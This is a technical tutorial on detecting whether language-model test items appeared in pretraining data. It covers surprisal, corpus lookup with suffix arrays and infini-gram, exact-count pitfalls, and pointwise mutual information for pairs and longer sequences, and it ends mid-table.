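# Checking whether test items were seen in a language model's pretraining data, using n-gram counts and pointwise mutual information

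## Why it matters whether a test item was in the training text

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text. It learns to do this by training on an enormous body of writing. Researchers then test what else it learned, such as rules of grammar or how to interpret a new combination of words. In a behavioural test, they give the model some text and measure its response without examining the computation in between.

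A language model's test items may already be in its training text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call this data contamination in their textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, and warn that a test sentence from the training set gets an artificially high probability. This is a serious flaw in a test of whether the model learned a general rule, because a model that remembers the sentence can pass without learning the rule. One remedy is to search the training text for the test items and work out how familiar each one was.

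### The basic terms

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A program called a tokenizer splits the text, and different models use different tokenizers. A common way to build a tokenizer's list of tokens is to start from single characters and repeatedly merge the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large text. Lists in use have 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. *Words and Tokens* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of a tokenizer built from text that lacks the word "lower", which it splits into "low" and "er" because both are on its list. Small differences in spelling can change how a word is split. In the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, "Anyhow" at the start of a sentence is two tokens, while "anyhow" after a space is one.

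An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens or words. "The water of" is a 3-gram, or trigram, and it contains two bigrams, "The water" and "water of".

The pretraining corpus is the text on which a model first learned to predict the next token (or, in models such as BERT, a missing one). Pythia, a family of open research models, was pretrained on a public corpus called the Pile. Many developers never disclose their corpus, so testers have to search another large collection instead, known as a proxy corpus.

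A probe item is the sequence on which the tester measures the model's response. Suppose the question is whether a model has learned that number words above one call for a plural noun. The tester supplies the words "two proud" and compares two continuations, "parents" and "parent". The probe item is "two proud parents", and "two proud parent" is its ungrammatical rival. Say the model gives "parents" a probability of 1/8 and "parent" a probability of 1/128. (All numbers about this item are invented.)

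Testers usually convert such probabilities into surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, so "parents" has a surprisal of 3 bits and "parent" one of 7. Each extra bit halves the probability. The measure comes from information theory, as *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) explains; that paper uses natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat. For a word of several tokens, *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) adds up the surprisals of the tokens, each computed given everything before it. The average surprisal per token over a whole text is the model's loss on that text. Training lowers the loss on the training text, which is why a low loss on a text looks like a sign that the model was trained on it.

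### How a test reads the probabilities

"Parents" and "parent" form a minimal pair, two strings that differ in one respect, one grammatical and one not. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain the method by arguing that a string's probability depends both on how likely anyone is to express its message and on whether the string expresses it grammatically. If two strings carry nearly the same message, the difference between their probabilities mostly reflects grammar. They argue that asking the model whether a sentence is grammatical works less well, because a model could have learned the grammar but not the meaning of the word "grammatical".

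Other tests use the same numbers differently. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, asked models questions like "Is a fake watch still a watch?" with five possible answers, from "Definitely not" to "Definitely yes", and took the answer with the lowest surprisal as the model's response. Thoma and Roth (2022), in *Is the Computation of Abstract Sameness Relations Human-Like in Neural Language Models?*, adapted a rule-learning experiment with infants. They showed a model many trigrams with one repetition pattern, then measured the surprisal of new trigrams that kept or broke the pattern. Both tests measure differences between probabilities, which many things besides a rule can produce.

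### One correct response, several explanations

The model in the invented example passed by making "parents" sixteen times as probable as "parent" after "two proud". It could have done so by applying a general rule about number words and plurals. It could also have memorized "two proud parents", if the phrase turns up often in birth announcements. Or, if "parents" is much more common than "parent" in the corpus, the model could favor it after almost any opening. Nobody can tell from the score alone which of these happened, and in practice all three may contribute.

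Testing more items can help show why a model prefers "parents" to "parent" after "two proud". If the reason is that "parents" is more common, the model should also prefer it after "one proud", where it is wrong. If the reason is that the model memorized the phrase, its preference for the plural should be weaker in "two proud plumbers", which may not be in the corpus. But the new items may have been in the training text too. "One proud parent" may also be a stock phrase, and a tester who hasn't looked it up can't rule out that the model memorized it.

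Language models now score almost perfectly on tests of many grammatical phenomena, which makes it more important to know whether they learned the rules or memorized examples. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold, 2026) examines this question for German articles, whose form depends on gender and case. Drechsel and colleagues computed which changes to a model's parameters would make it swap one article for another in one particular combination of gender and case. Those changes frequently altered article choice in unrelated combinations too, and they conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorized associations. The inference is arguable, since a system that had learned the rules could also use the same parameters for several combinations, but it shows that a near-perfect score leaves open whether a model learned the rules.

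### Familiar items and strange items mislead in opposite directions

A model can score well on familiar test items without having learned the rule they are meant to test. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) reports that pretrained models' scores on tests of compositionality, the ability to combine known words in new ways, dropped drastically when the words were replaced with ones that had not occurred in pretraining. Models without any pretraining, for which all the words were equally new, showed no such drop. The replacement therefore had not made the task itself harder, and familiar words had probably inflated the pretrained models' scores.

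However, a pretrained model may handle a bizarre string badly even when it has learned the rule. *MORFES* (2026), a benchmark of word inflection in Modern Greek, reports that language models asked to inflect an invented word tend to return the form of a frequent real word instead. The wrong answer could mean that the model lacks the rule, or that a similar, familiar word interfered with a rule it has learned.

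Hu and colleagues give an example without invented words. GPT-2, a model from 2019, assigned a higher surprisal to the grammatical "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". People write about one moon far more often than about several, and the higher probability of that message outweighed the grammatical error. A tester who looked only at those two strings would conclude that GPT-2 had not learned subject-verb agreement, but the comparison cannot establish that.

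Test designers have tried several ways to keep memorization from explaining a correct answer. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses only invented words, so that memorized data cannot be mistaken for generalization. *MORFES* uses real Greek words, with a preference for rare ones, on the reasoning that a model is less likely to have memorized their correct forms. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that plausible output does not reveal which process produced it. They describe fictional languages to a model in plain English, give no example sentences, and choose rules for which familiar patterns often lead away from the right answer.

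These designs either replace ordinary language with something odd or assume that rare means unseen. Looking the items up in the training text lets a tester keep ordinary sentences and still know which ones appeared there. The tester still has to decide what should count as a rule. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues that much of language consists of flexible, partly fixed constructions, and that tests built on the idea of algebraic rules can overestimate or underestimate a model for that reason alone.

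### Three senses of "seen"

Researchers say that a model has "seen" an item and can mean quite different things by it.

In the plainest sense, a test item was in the training text if its string occurs in the corpus. We can measure this by counting the places where exactly that sequence of tokens occurs. Counts vary a good deal between corpora. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, reports that a sentence from the middle of *Moby Dick* occurs about a hundred times in the pretraining corpus of OLMo 2, an open model family, and about ten times in the Pile.

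Saying that a string was in the training text may also mean that it occurs there more often than chance predicts. Common words often appear next to each other by chance. Take an invented corpus of a billion tokens in which every twentieth token is "the". If the tokens were in random order, one pair in four hundred would be "the the", or about 2.5 million pairs. Suppose the actual count is 40,000, mostly typing errors. Then "the the" is common, but far less common than chance predicts. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures this difference as the logarithm of the ratio of the actual count to the count expected by chance. It is positive for strings that occur more often than chance predicts and negative for those that occur less often, such as "the the".

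The strongest claim is that exposure to the item changed the model's behavior. Establishing this requires testing the model, because corpus statistics alone can't show it. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) studies binomials, which are phrases like "bread and butter" that people could also say in the other order. For each phrase, the paper computes one probability from the corpus counts of the two orders and another from the likelihoods the model gives them. With invented counts of 900 for "bread and butter" and 100 for "butter and bread", the corpus probability is 900.5 divided by 1,001, or about 0.90. The formula adds half an occurrence to each order so that a zero count does not produce a probability of zero. The model's probability might be 0.99 or 0.6. Only a comparison over many phrases can show whether the two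 probabilities are correlated, and even then something else, such as the sound or meaning of the words, may influence both.

The different senses of "seen" are easy to confuse. When Thoma and Roth write of "seen" trigrams, they mean trigrams that occur at least 20 times in the part of the corpus they searched and rank near the top by PMI. This definition covers occurrence and cohesion, but not whether the models' behaviour depended on that exposure. A string can occur in the corpus and leave almost no trace in a model's behaviour. Nik Khah found only a faint trace at the counts typical of ordinary sentences. A model can also give a high probability to a string that never occurred, if it resembles enough strings that did.

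### Looking up is different from guessing

Many researchers have tried to determine whether a text was in a model's training data without access to the corpus. This is called membership inference, and it relies only on the model's outputs. In the simplest version, the tester computes the model's loss on the text and classifies the text as training data if the loss is below a threshold.

Membership inference, which tries to tell whether a text was in a model's training data, works poorly. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tried 18 methods on OLMo 2, and the best reached an average AUC of 0.68. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, inserted documents into a training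 run and found that a single exposure raised a document's likelihood on average but rarely made it identifiable as training data.

Shi and colleagues needed texts for their benchmark that were certainly not in the training data, so they indexed the full training corpus and kept a candidate as a non-member only if fewer than 20% of its 13-grams occurred there. Even research on guessing whether a text was in the training data therefore depends on a searchable corpus.

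Behavioural tests give a further reason to prefer corpus lookup. Suppose a tester uses the model's loss to sort test items into seen and unseen, then reports that the model does better on the seen ones. If the test score is itself a surprisal, items that are easy for the model will be classed as seen and also score well, whether or not they were in the training text. A corpus count is computed without the model, so it can be wrong, especially if it comes from a proxy corpus, but not merely because the model found a sentence easy.

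The procedure starts by counting each probe item in the corpus, computing its PMI, setting a minimum count below which the PMI is too unreliable to use, and sorting the items into seen, unseen and undecided. The next step is to check whether an item's corpus count has a detectable effect on the probability the model assigns to it. It makes sense to compare test results on seen and unseen items, and ask whether the model learned the rule, only after these steps.

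## Counting the item in the training text

To count "two proud parents", a tester has to choose a text to search, a unit to count in, the spellings to include and the length of the string. Each choice can change the count substantially.

### Which text to search

The best text to search is the pretraining corpus of the model under test, if its developer has published it. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases. For 14, from families such as OLMo, K2 and Marin, the developers had disclosed enough for others to replicate the pretraining data. The other 27, which include Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma models, can be downloaded but lack that disclosure. Islam and Zaman grouped the releases partly by whether the data was available, so a clean split is expected, but testers can use it to see where an exact lookup is possible.

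| Model | Text to search | Kind of lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo | The Pile | Exact, in a public index |
| OLMo 2 | OLMo-mix-1124 and the data of later training stages | Exact, in a public index |
| Olmo 3 | Dolma 3 and the data of later training stages | Exact, once the tester has built an index |
| Open-GPT2 | OpenWebText | Exact, once the tester has built an index |
| GPT-2 | OpenWebText as a proxy | A guess |
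| Llama 2 | RedPajama as a proxy | A guess |

The Pythia family also includes models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile. For those models, counts in the full Pile are too high.

OpenAI never released WebText, the 40 GB of web pages on which GPT-2 trained. OpenWebText is an open imitation of it, so counts from OpenWebText only estimate how often GPT-2 saw an item. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) avoids this problem by testing Open-GPT2, a set of models with GPT-2's design that other researchers had trained on OpenWebText. If the question doesn't depend on one particular model, picking a model with an open corpus is much easier than finding a good proxy.

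Counts from a proxy corpus can be badly off, because the count for a given sentence can differ widely between large English corpora. Nik Khah looked up 747 sentences from the middle of six classic novels in OLMo-mix and in the Pile. The rank correlation between the two sets of counts was only 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A *Sherlock Holmes* sentence occurred five times in OLMo-mix and fourteen times in the Pile, while *Moby Dick* sentences were much more common in OLMo-mix. Most of the variation was between books, so it probably reflects how many copies of each novel a corpus contains. Counts for everyday phrases may agree better, because those phrases come from many sources. A tester can easily check this by counting the items in two proxies and comparing the rankings.

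A proxy should also be no newer than the model. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a purpose-built proxy of about 600 billion tokens from 14 sources, including scientific papers, Reddit and fiction, restricted where possible to text written by December 2022. For news, *Infini-News* (2026) provides public indexes of 1.3 billion articles, which a tester can split by publication date at a model's training cutoff.

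### Text the index leaves out

Developers often finish pretraining on a smaller, selected collection (mid-training) and then train the model further to follow instructions (post-training). An index of the main corpus omits the data from both stages. For OLMo 2, one public index covers OLMo-mix-1124, which has about 4.6 trillion tokens. Another, described in *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), adds 34 billion tokens of mid-training data and 1.6 billion of post-training data. Subtracting an item's count in the first index from its count in the second gives the number of occurrences in the later stages.

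The larger index leaves out mid-training sources that were already in the pretraining data, so it does not show that the model was trained on those texts again. It also contains the post-training data, which was not used to train the base model (the version before post-training).

The nonprofit Ai2 publishes Olmo 3's training data stage by stage. The *Olmo 3 pre-training* page distinguishes the "pool" of text the developers considered from the "mix" they used. Counts from an index of the pool would include sentences the model was never trained on.

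Some training text is not on the web. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose data includes machine-translated German, synthetic German and a commercially licensed corpus. Outsiders can't search the licensed corpus. If a translation program produced an odd German phrase thousands of times, the model could assign that phrase a high probability even though it is rare in every web crawl.

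Even a complete index counts how often an item occurs in the corpus, which may differ from how often the model trained on it. *What Survives a Loop?* (2026) lists OPT-125M with a corpus of about 180 billion tokens and a training schedule of 300 billion, so the model trained on each text about 1.7 times on average. The total number of tokens in GPT-2's training schedule is not public.

### How a suffix array counts a phrase

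Reading the whole corpus to count matches for each item would take far too long. A suffix array replaces the repeated reading with one large sort. A small example is the seven-token text "two proud parents met two proud plumbers".

A suffix is the stretch of text from one token to the end. The toy text has seven of them, one for each starting token. Here they are in alphabetical order:

| Rank | Starts at token | Suffix |
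|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | met two proud plumbers |
| 2 | 3 | parents met two proud plumbers |
| 3 | 7 | plumbers |
| 4 | 2 | proud parents met two proud plumbers |
| 5 | 6 | proud plumbers |
| 6 | 1 | two proud parents met two proud plumbers |
| 7 | 5 | two proud plumbers |

The suffix array is the middle column: 4, 3, 7, 2, 6, 1, 5. The program needs to store only these numbers and the text, since each number is the position where a suffix starts.

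Suffixes that begin alike sort together, so all the occurrences of "proud" now form one block, at ranks 4 and 5. To measure the block, the program runs two binary searches, one for each end. In each search, it looks at the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain that end, and repeats.

1. To find where the block starts, it looks at rank 4, which begins with "proud", so the start is there or earlier. Ranks 2 and 3 ("parents" and "plumbers") both come before "proud". The block starts at rank 4.
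2. To find where the block ends, it looks at rank 4 (inside the block), rank 6 (past it) and rank 5 (inside). The first rank past the block is 6.

The count is 6 − 4 = 2.

The phrase "proud parent" belongs just before "proud parents" in alphabetical order, and no suffix begins with it. Both searches for it therefore end at rank 4, and the count is 4 − 4 = 0. At least one of the entries on either side of that position begins with the longest opening part of the query that occurs in the text, here the single word "proud". OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages of a model's output in its training data, uses this fact to get the longest match from a single search.

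Doubling the text adds only one step to each search. A trillion tokens take about 40 steps.

### Searching trillions of tokens

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) builds suffix arrays for corpora of up to 3 trillion tokens. The index takes 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token ID and 5 for its entry in the suffix array, so RedPajama, with 1.4 trillion tokens, needs about 10 terabytes. A conventional table of every five-token sequence in the same corpus would take 28 terabytes and could not count six-token sequences. When a corpus is too large to sort at once, infini-gram splits it into parts, searches each and adds up the counts. The index stays on disk, and a count takes about 20 milliseconds or less whether the query has two tokens or a thousand.

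Anyone can query infini-gram over the internet. Its documentation page, *API Endpoint*, lists indexes of OLMo-mix, the full training data of three OLMo models, DCLM-baseline, Dolma 1.7, RedPajama, the Pile and C4. Ai2 (2026) reported in August that a group at Stony Brook University was using the engine to trace the language of books flagged as AI-written. Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026), in *InfiniSearch*, call it the only public, searchable index of a pretraining corpus at this scale that they know of. They add that older search tools have gone offline or require users to host them.

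*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces storage with a compressed structure called an FM-index, which keeps only every 32nd entry of the suffix array and works out the others during the search. Its index is 44% of the size of the text, while infini-gram's is 3.5 times the size of the tokenized text. Searches are slower, taking up to 0.4 seconds for a string of ten characters or fewer and up to 25 seconds for a thousand characters. Infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* page offers queries and downloads for the Pile, DCLM-baseline and seven snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from January to July 2025. The Common Crawl snapshots are too recent to serve as proxies for the training data of older models.

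Counts from different corpora mean little side by side until the tester divides them by corpus size. For example, the documentation pages for infini-gram and infini-gram mini both use "University of Washington" as a sample query. Infini-gram finds it 2,349,754 times in RedPajama, and infini-gram mini finds it 3,202,538 times in DCLM-baseline. But DCLM-baseline is about three times as large, so the phrase occurs only about 740 times per billion tokens there, compared with about 1,700 in RedPajama.

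A tester whose corpus is on neither list has to build an index, which has become much faster. Liu and colleagues needed about two days to index RedPajama on a server with 128 processor cores. *Cascade* (Khan and Pandey, 2026) moved the sorting to a graphics processor (GPU) and indexed the 198 billion tokens of C4 in 23 minutes and the 238 billion tokens of the Pile in 37 minutes. The server had one GPU and a terabyte of ordinary memory, enough for about 420 billion tokens in one index, so a corpus of several trillion would still need splitting.

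Infini-gram's index of the Pile has 383 billion tokens, many more than Khan and Pandey's, so the two must use different copies of the Pile or different tokenizers. When a calculation divides a count by the corpus size, both numbers should come from the same index.

For Olmo 3, *The COUNT* (Magnusson, Smith and Koh, 2026) provides ready-made counts of every sequence of up to six tokens in the training corpus, Dolma 3. The main table built from these counts is much less complete. It omits sequences of four to six tokens that occur fewer than seven times and stores only the 32 most frequent continuations of any prefix, so a phrase missing from the table may still be in the corpus.

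### Tokens, words or characters

Nearly all of infini-gram's public indexes use the Llama 2 tokenizer, while the model under test usually has its own. This makes little difference when counting a whole phrase, because the service splits the query the same way as the corpus. It matters more when the tester needs counts of the phrase's parts, because "parents" could be one token in one tokenizer and two in another. Michaelov and colleagues compared models with different tokenizers, so they counted words. For a single model, an index built with that model's tokenizer gives counts in the tokens the model uses.

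A token-based search matches text only at token boundaries. In infini-gram, a query for "a" counts the token for "a" after a space, not the letter inside other words. Testers usually want this, but a word can also be the first token of a longer word. If the tokenizer splits "lower" into "low" and "er", a search for "low" also counts "lower".

Infini-gram mini searches the raw characters, which makes the problem worse. Every "two proud parents" contains "two proud parent", so the ungrammatical string can never have a lower count than the grammatical one. The tester has to subtract the counts of the longer forms ("parents", "parental", "parenting") from the count of the shorter one. The tester also has to exclude matches that start in the middle of a word, since a search for "ten proud parents" also finds "often proud parents".

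### An exact count is a floor

A search for exact matches misses any copy that differs even slightly. For example, a search for "two proud parents" misses the phrase when it starts a sentence with a capital letter, or when a line break replaces one of the spaces. After an opening quotation mark, the first word has no space before it, and many tokenizers then use a different token. If the item contains an apostrophe, the straight and curly versions are different characters. For these reasons, Nik Khah treats the count as the minimum number of times the model saw the sentence. The true number is probably higher.

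The floor applies only to text that the model really read. A count from a proxy corpus can be too high or too low.

Testers can raise this lower bound by searching for likely variants and adding the counts. Suppose "two proud parents" occurs 600 times, "Two proud parents" 200 times and the version with a line break 15 times, for a total of 815. The variants must not overlap. The 200 already includes "Two proud parents," with a comma, so adding that variant would count those occurrences twice. Ruckdeschel and colleagues handle capitals by joining the variants in one query, as in "vicarious OR Vicarious". For a short list, separate queries are easier to check.

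The count of the exact string is worth keeping alongside the total, because the model was tested on one particular sequence of tokens. How much it learned about that sequence from a capitalized variant is an open question.

Adding variants doesn't help with rewording. No list of spellings will find "both parents were proud".

### How long the string should be

A longer string has more places where copies can differ. Nik Khah extended twelve passages from novels word by word and counted the matches at each length. Most counts held steady up to 40 words, which suggests that the matches were complete copies of the book. For a minority, the count fell by a factor of ten or more past 25 words, where the copies began to differ in formatting. One count reached zero by the tenth word. Paragraphs of 140 words typically had a count of zero, although the books were certainly in the corpus. Nik Khah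 settled on sentences of 10 to 16 words, which were long enough to identify a single book but short enough for exact matching to find its copies.

The same weakness appears with computer code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did well at tracing code with changed variable names when the excerpt was 7 tokens long, but did much worse than another method on excerpts of more than 15 tokens. Longer excerpts are more likely to contain a changed name, and a single changed name breaks the match.

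A tester should search for a test item of a few words whole, but can search for a long one in pieces. Xu and colleagues cut each text into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, starting a new piece at every word, and compute the share of pieces that occur in the corpus. They call a text clean if the share is below 20% and dirty if it is 80% or more. This method tolerates a changed comma because the change affects only the pieces that contain it. But stock phrases from many different documents can also produce a high share, so a high share doesn't prove that the corpus contains the whole text.

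### Before trusting a zero

A search can return a count of zero because the service is down or the query is badly formed, even if the phrase is in the training text. Nik Khah therefore began every batch with "It is a truth universally acknowledged", the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, and saved no results if that phrase's count was zero.

This check shows that the index is working, but it can't detect a stray character in the test items, such as a double space left over from a spreadsheet. Infini-gram returns the tokens it searched for along with the count, and comparing those tokens with the intended phrase catches such mistakes. When something has gone wrong, the reply also contains an "error" field, which a program should check for before reading the count.

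Infini-gram counts single phrases exactly, but a query that joins phrases with "AND" can return zero even when the training text contains matches. If one of the phrases has more than 50,000 matches, infini-gram by default examines only a random sample of them, so a query such as "birds AND oil" may return zero, according to its documentation.

Indexes also disappear. infini-gram's *Changelog* for June 2024 announced that the Dolma 1.6 index would be deprecated on July 7, nine days after a newer version came out. Testers should record the index name and search date, or others may be unable to reproduce the counts.

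### Counting documents as well

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "two proud parents" has a count of 900, with 600 occurrences on one long page of birth announcements and the other 300 in 300 separate documents. The document count is then 301. Within the long page, a model can predict the phrase by copying it from a few lines earlier, so the repetitions probably teach it less than 600 separate encounters would. Two phrases with the same count can therefore differ greatly in how widely people use them, and the document count shows this difference.

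Infini-gram's count query doesn't return the number of documents that contain a phrase, but the tester can work it out if the phrase is rare. A "find" query gives the block of ranks that match the phrase, and a second query returns the document at any of those ranks, with an identifying number. The tester can then fetch every match and count the different documents.

For a common phrase, the tester can estimate the document count from a random sample of matches. For each sampled match, the tester counts how often the phrase occurs in that document and takes the reciprocal. The estimate is the average of these reciprocals multiplied by the total number of matches. In the example, 600 matches contribute 1/600 each and 300 contribute 1 each, so the average over all 900 matches is 301/900, which gives 301 documents. The sample has to be random because neighboring ranks hold passages that continue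 in the same way and are often copies of one another.

Very long documents are hard to read in full, because the service returns at most 10,000 tokens at a time and Liu and colleagues found documents of 20 million tokens. A document count also includes duplicates. If a hundred websites carry the same news story, the corpus may hold a hundred documents that all repeat one author's use of the phrase. Reading a few dozen of the matches usually shows whether this has happened.

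## Computing PMI for pairs and longer sequences

PMI compares the actual count of a sequence with the count expected by chance. To compute it, a tester needs the counts of the sequence and its parts, and the size of the corpus.

### The formula for two tokens

Take a corpus of N tokens and write C(x) for the count of token x. A token picked at random is x with probability C(x)/N. If tokens occurred independently of one another, the probability of finding x and then y at a given place would be C(x)/N times C(y)/N. A pair can start at about N places, so the expected count is

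expected count of xy = N · (C(x)/N) · (C(y)/N) = C(x)·C(y) / N

PMI is the logarithm of the actual count divided by the expected count:

PMI(xy) = log₂( N·C(xy) / (C(x)·C(y)) )

With base-2 logarithms, a PMI of 1 bit means that the pair occurs twice as often as expected, 3 bits means eight times as often, and −1 bit means half as often. Most papers write the same formula with probabilities, as the logarithm of the pair's probability divided by the product of the two tokens' probabilities.

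PMI comes from Robert Fano's 1961 textbook on information theory. Fano called it mutual information, a name that now usually means the average of PMI over all possible pairs. Church and Hanks (1990) applied it to words in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, to help dictionary makers find typical word combinations without reading thousands of example lines. In 44,344,077 words of Associated Press news, "set" occurred 13,046 times and "off" 20,693 times, which gives an expected count of about 6.1 for the pair. The pair actually occurred 463 times, or 76 times as many, for a PMI of 6.2 bits.

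The count of 463 includes cases like "set it off", because Church and Hanks counted "off" in any of the four positions after "set". The pair could therefore occur by chance in four positions instead of one, and they note that correcting for this subtracts 2 bits from every score. Scores based only on adjacent tokens don't need the correction, but they aren't comparable with theirs.

PMI also depends on word order. In the same news text, "doctors" came before "nurses" 99 times and after it 10 times. The expected count is the same for both orders, so PMI is 3.3 bits higher when "doctors" comes first.

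Other papers define co-occurrence differently. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, describes a version of PMI for words in one grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) uses PMI to study why models prefer orders like "those three old bridges", with the adjective next to the noun. One proposal is that the words most strongly associated with the noun stand closest to it. As that proposal predicts, the average PMI with the noun in the training corpus was 3.24 for adjectives, 2.59 for numerals and 0.82 for demonstratives such as "those". But the paper compared each adjective only with other adjectives, and each numeral only with other numerals, so a calculation over all tokens would have given different numbers.

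The corpus size N isn't always known. *Using the Web as an Implicit Training Set* (2019) estimated it at 8 trillion words by assuming 8 billion web pages of about 1,000 words each. If that estimate was twice the true size, every pair's score was 1 bit too high. The pairs would still rank the same, but a rule such as "keep everything above 3 bits" would keep more of them. The paper also summed the counts of all inflected forms of a word. That wouldn't work for a grammar test, because "proud parent" and "proud parents" would get the same score.

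### Three tokens, and what the score leaves out

For a trigram, the expected count has one more factor:

expected count of xyz = N · (C(x)/N) · (C(y)/N) · (C(z)/N) = C(x)·C(y)·C(z) / N²

PMI(xyz) = log₂( N²·C(xyz) / (C(x)·C(y)·C(z)) )

Each additional token multiplies the denominator by that token's count and the numerator by N, so the numerator for n tokens contains N to the power n − 1.

Here are two invented trigrams in a corpus of a billion tokens (N = 10⁹):

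| | Count of each token | Expected count | Actual count | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trigram | 100,000 | 0.001 | 20 | 14.3 bits |
| Second trigram | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 bits |

In the first row, the three token counts multiply to 10¹⁵, and dividing by N² = 10¹⁸ gives an expected count of 0.001. The trigram therefore occurs 20,000 times as often as expected. The trigram in the second row occurs exactly as often as expected.

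The corpus contains the second trigram fifty times as often as the first, but a tester who looked only at PMI might call the first familiar and the second new. PMI measures cohesion, or how strongly the tokens go together, while the count measures exposure, or how often the model had a chance to learn the sequence. A test of memorization needs the count as well as PMI, because a thousand occurrences are plenty to learn from, whether or not chance could have produced them.

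In real text, frequent pairs can also have lower PMI than rarer ones. In *PMI-Masking*, Levine, Lenz and colleagues (2020) ranked the word pairs in Wikipedia and a collection of books by PMI. "Book is" occurred 34,772 times but ranked about 760,000th, while "Boolean algebra" occurred 849 times and ranked about 16,000th. In the news text that Church and Hanks searched, "honorary" followed by "doctor" scored 11.3 bits on 12 occurrences, while "a" followed by "doctors" scored 0.95 on 41. Subtracting 2 bits to correct for their wide counting window puts the second score below zero.

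### One strong pair can carry the whole score

The trigram formula can give a phrase a high score just because two of its words are strongly associated. It compares the trigram's probability with the probability expected if all three tokens were independent. Levine and colleagues give the example "Kuala Lumpur is", in which "Kuala" and "Lumpur" almost always occur together but "is" could follow nearly any noun. The phrase ranked about 43,000th among all trigrams in their corpus, far above "editor in chief", at 210,000th.

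The simple score splits into two parts:

PMI(xyz) = PMI(xy) + log₂( N·C(xyz) / (C(xy)·C(z)) )

The first part is the PMI of the opening pair. The second treats that pair as a single unit and measures how strongly it is associated with the third token. For "Kuala Lumpur is", the first part is very large and the second is close to zero.

To fix this, Levine and colleagues consider every way of cutting the sequence into shorter pieces. For each way, they score the sequence by comparing its actual count with the count expected if the pieces were independent. The lowest score is the sequence's PMI. A phrase therefore scores high only if it occurs much more often than expected however it is cut. With this change, "Kuala Lumpur is" dropped to about 1,600,000th place, and "editor in chief" rose to 33,000th.

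As a worked example, suppose the earlier probe item, "two proud parents", appears 600 times in a corpus of a trillion tokens. The other counts, also invented, are 1 billion for "two", 15 million for "proud", 200 million for "parents", 20,000 for "two proud" and 150,000 for "proud parents".

| Pieces | Expected count | Actual ÷ expected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| two / proud / parents | 3 | 200 | 7.6 bits |
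| two proud / parents | 4 | 150 | 7.2 bits |
| two / proud parents | 150 | 4 | 2.0 bits |

The first row uses the simple formula and gives 7.6 bits. The minimum over all cuts is 2.0 bits, from the third row. Most of the 7.6 bits come from the stock phrase "proud parents", and "two" precedes it only four times as often as chance predicts. This matters because the test is about the number word, and a model that had memorized "proud parents" could get the plural right after "two" without ever having seen the trigram. The simple score doesn't show how much of the association lies in the pair.

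The computation grows slowly with sequence length. A trigram can be split in three ways and needs six counts, for its three tokens, its two pairs and the whole trigram. A five-token sequence can be split in fifteen ways and needs fifteen counts, which an index like infini-gram can still return in moments.

Levine and colleagues developed the minimum-based measure to improve the training of models like BERT, which learn by predicting hidden tokens. If only "Lumpur" is hidden, the model can fill it in from "Kuala" and learns little from the rest of the sentence. The researchers therefore hid high-PMI phrases as units, choosing the phrases by the simple formula for some models and by the minimum for others. After the longest training on the most text, models scored 83.0 with the simple formula and 84.9 with the minimum on the test questions of SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension benchmark. After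 shorter training on less text, the difference was only 0.1 points on the benchmark's development questions. So the minimum probably picks out better phrases, but these results are weak evidence about which measure better predicts what a model has memorized. The main reason to prefer the minimum for probe items is the arithmetic above.

PMI can be extended beyond pairs in other ways. *Two Multivariate Generalizations of Pointwise Mutual Information* (Van de Cruys, 2011) calls the simple formula "specific correlation" and traces it to a measure from 1960. It also describes specific interaction information, which multiplies the probabilities of the three pairs and divides by the probabilities of the three single words and of the whole triple. Van de Cruys tried both on combinations of subject, verb and object in a Dutch newspaper corpus, and judged the 100 highest-scoring triples from each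 by hand. Specific correlation found 31 set phrases or similar combinations, compared with 24 for specific interaction information and none for ranking by raw frequency.

For the verb "play", however, the top five triples by specific correlation were all about playing a role, such as "nationality plays a role", "descent plays a role" and "coincidence plays a role". As with "Kuala Lumpur is", one strong pair raises the score of any triple that contains it. The alternative avoided this problem, but it is a poor choice for finding familiar test items because the triple's own probability is in the denominator. If all the other counts stay the same, the score falls as the triple becomes more common.

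### Repeated tokens

Some tests use sequences that contain the same token twice, such as "very very good", which has the pattern AAB. Suppose, with invented counts, that N is a billion, "very" and "good" each occur 100,000 times, "very very" occurs 2,000 times, "very good" 1,000 times and the whole trigram 20 times.

| Pieces | Expected count | Actual ÷ expected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
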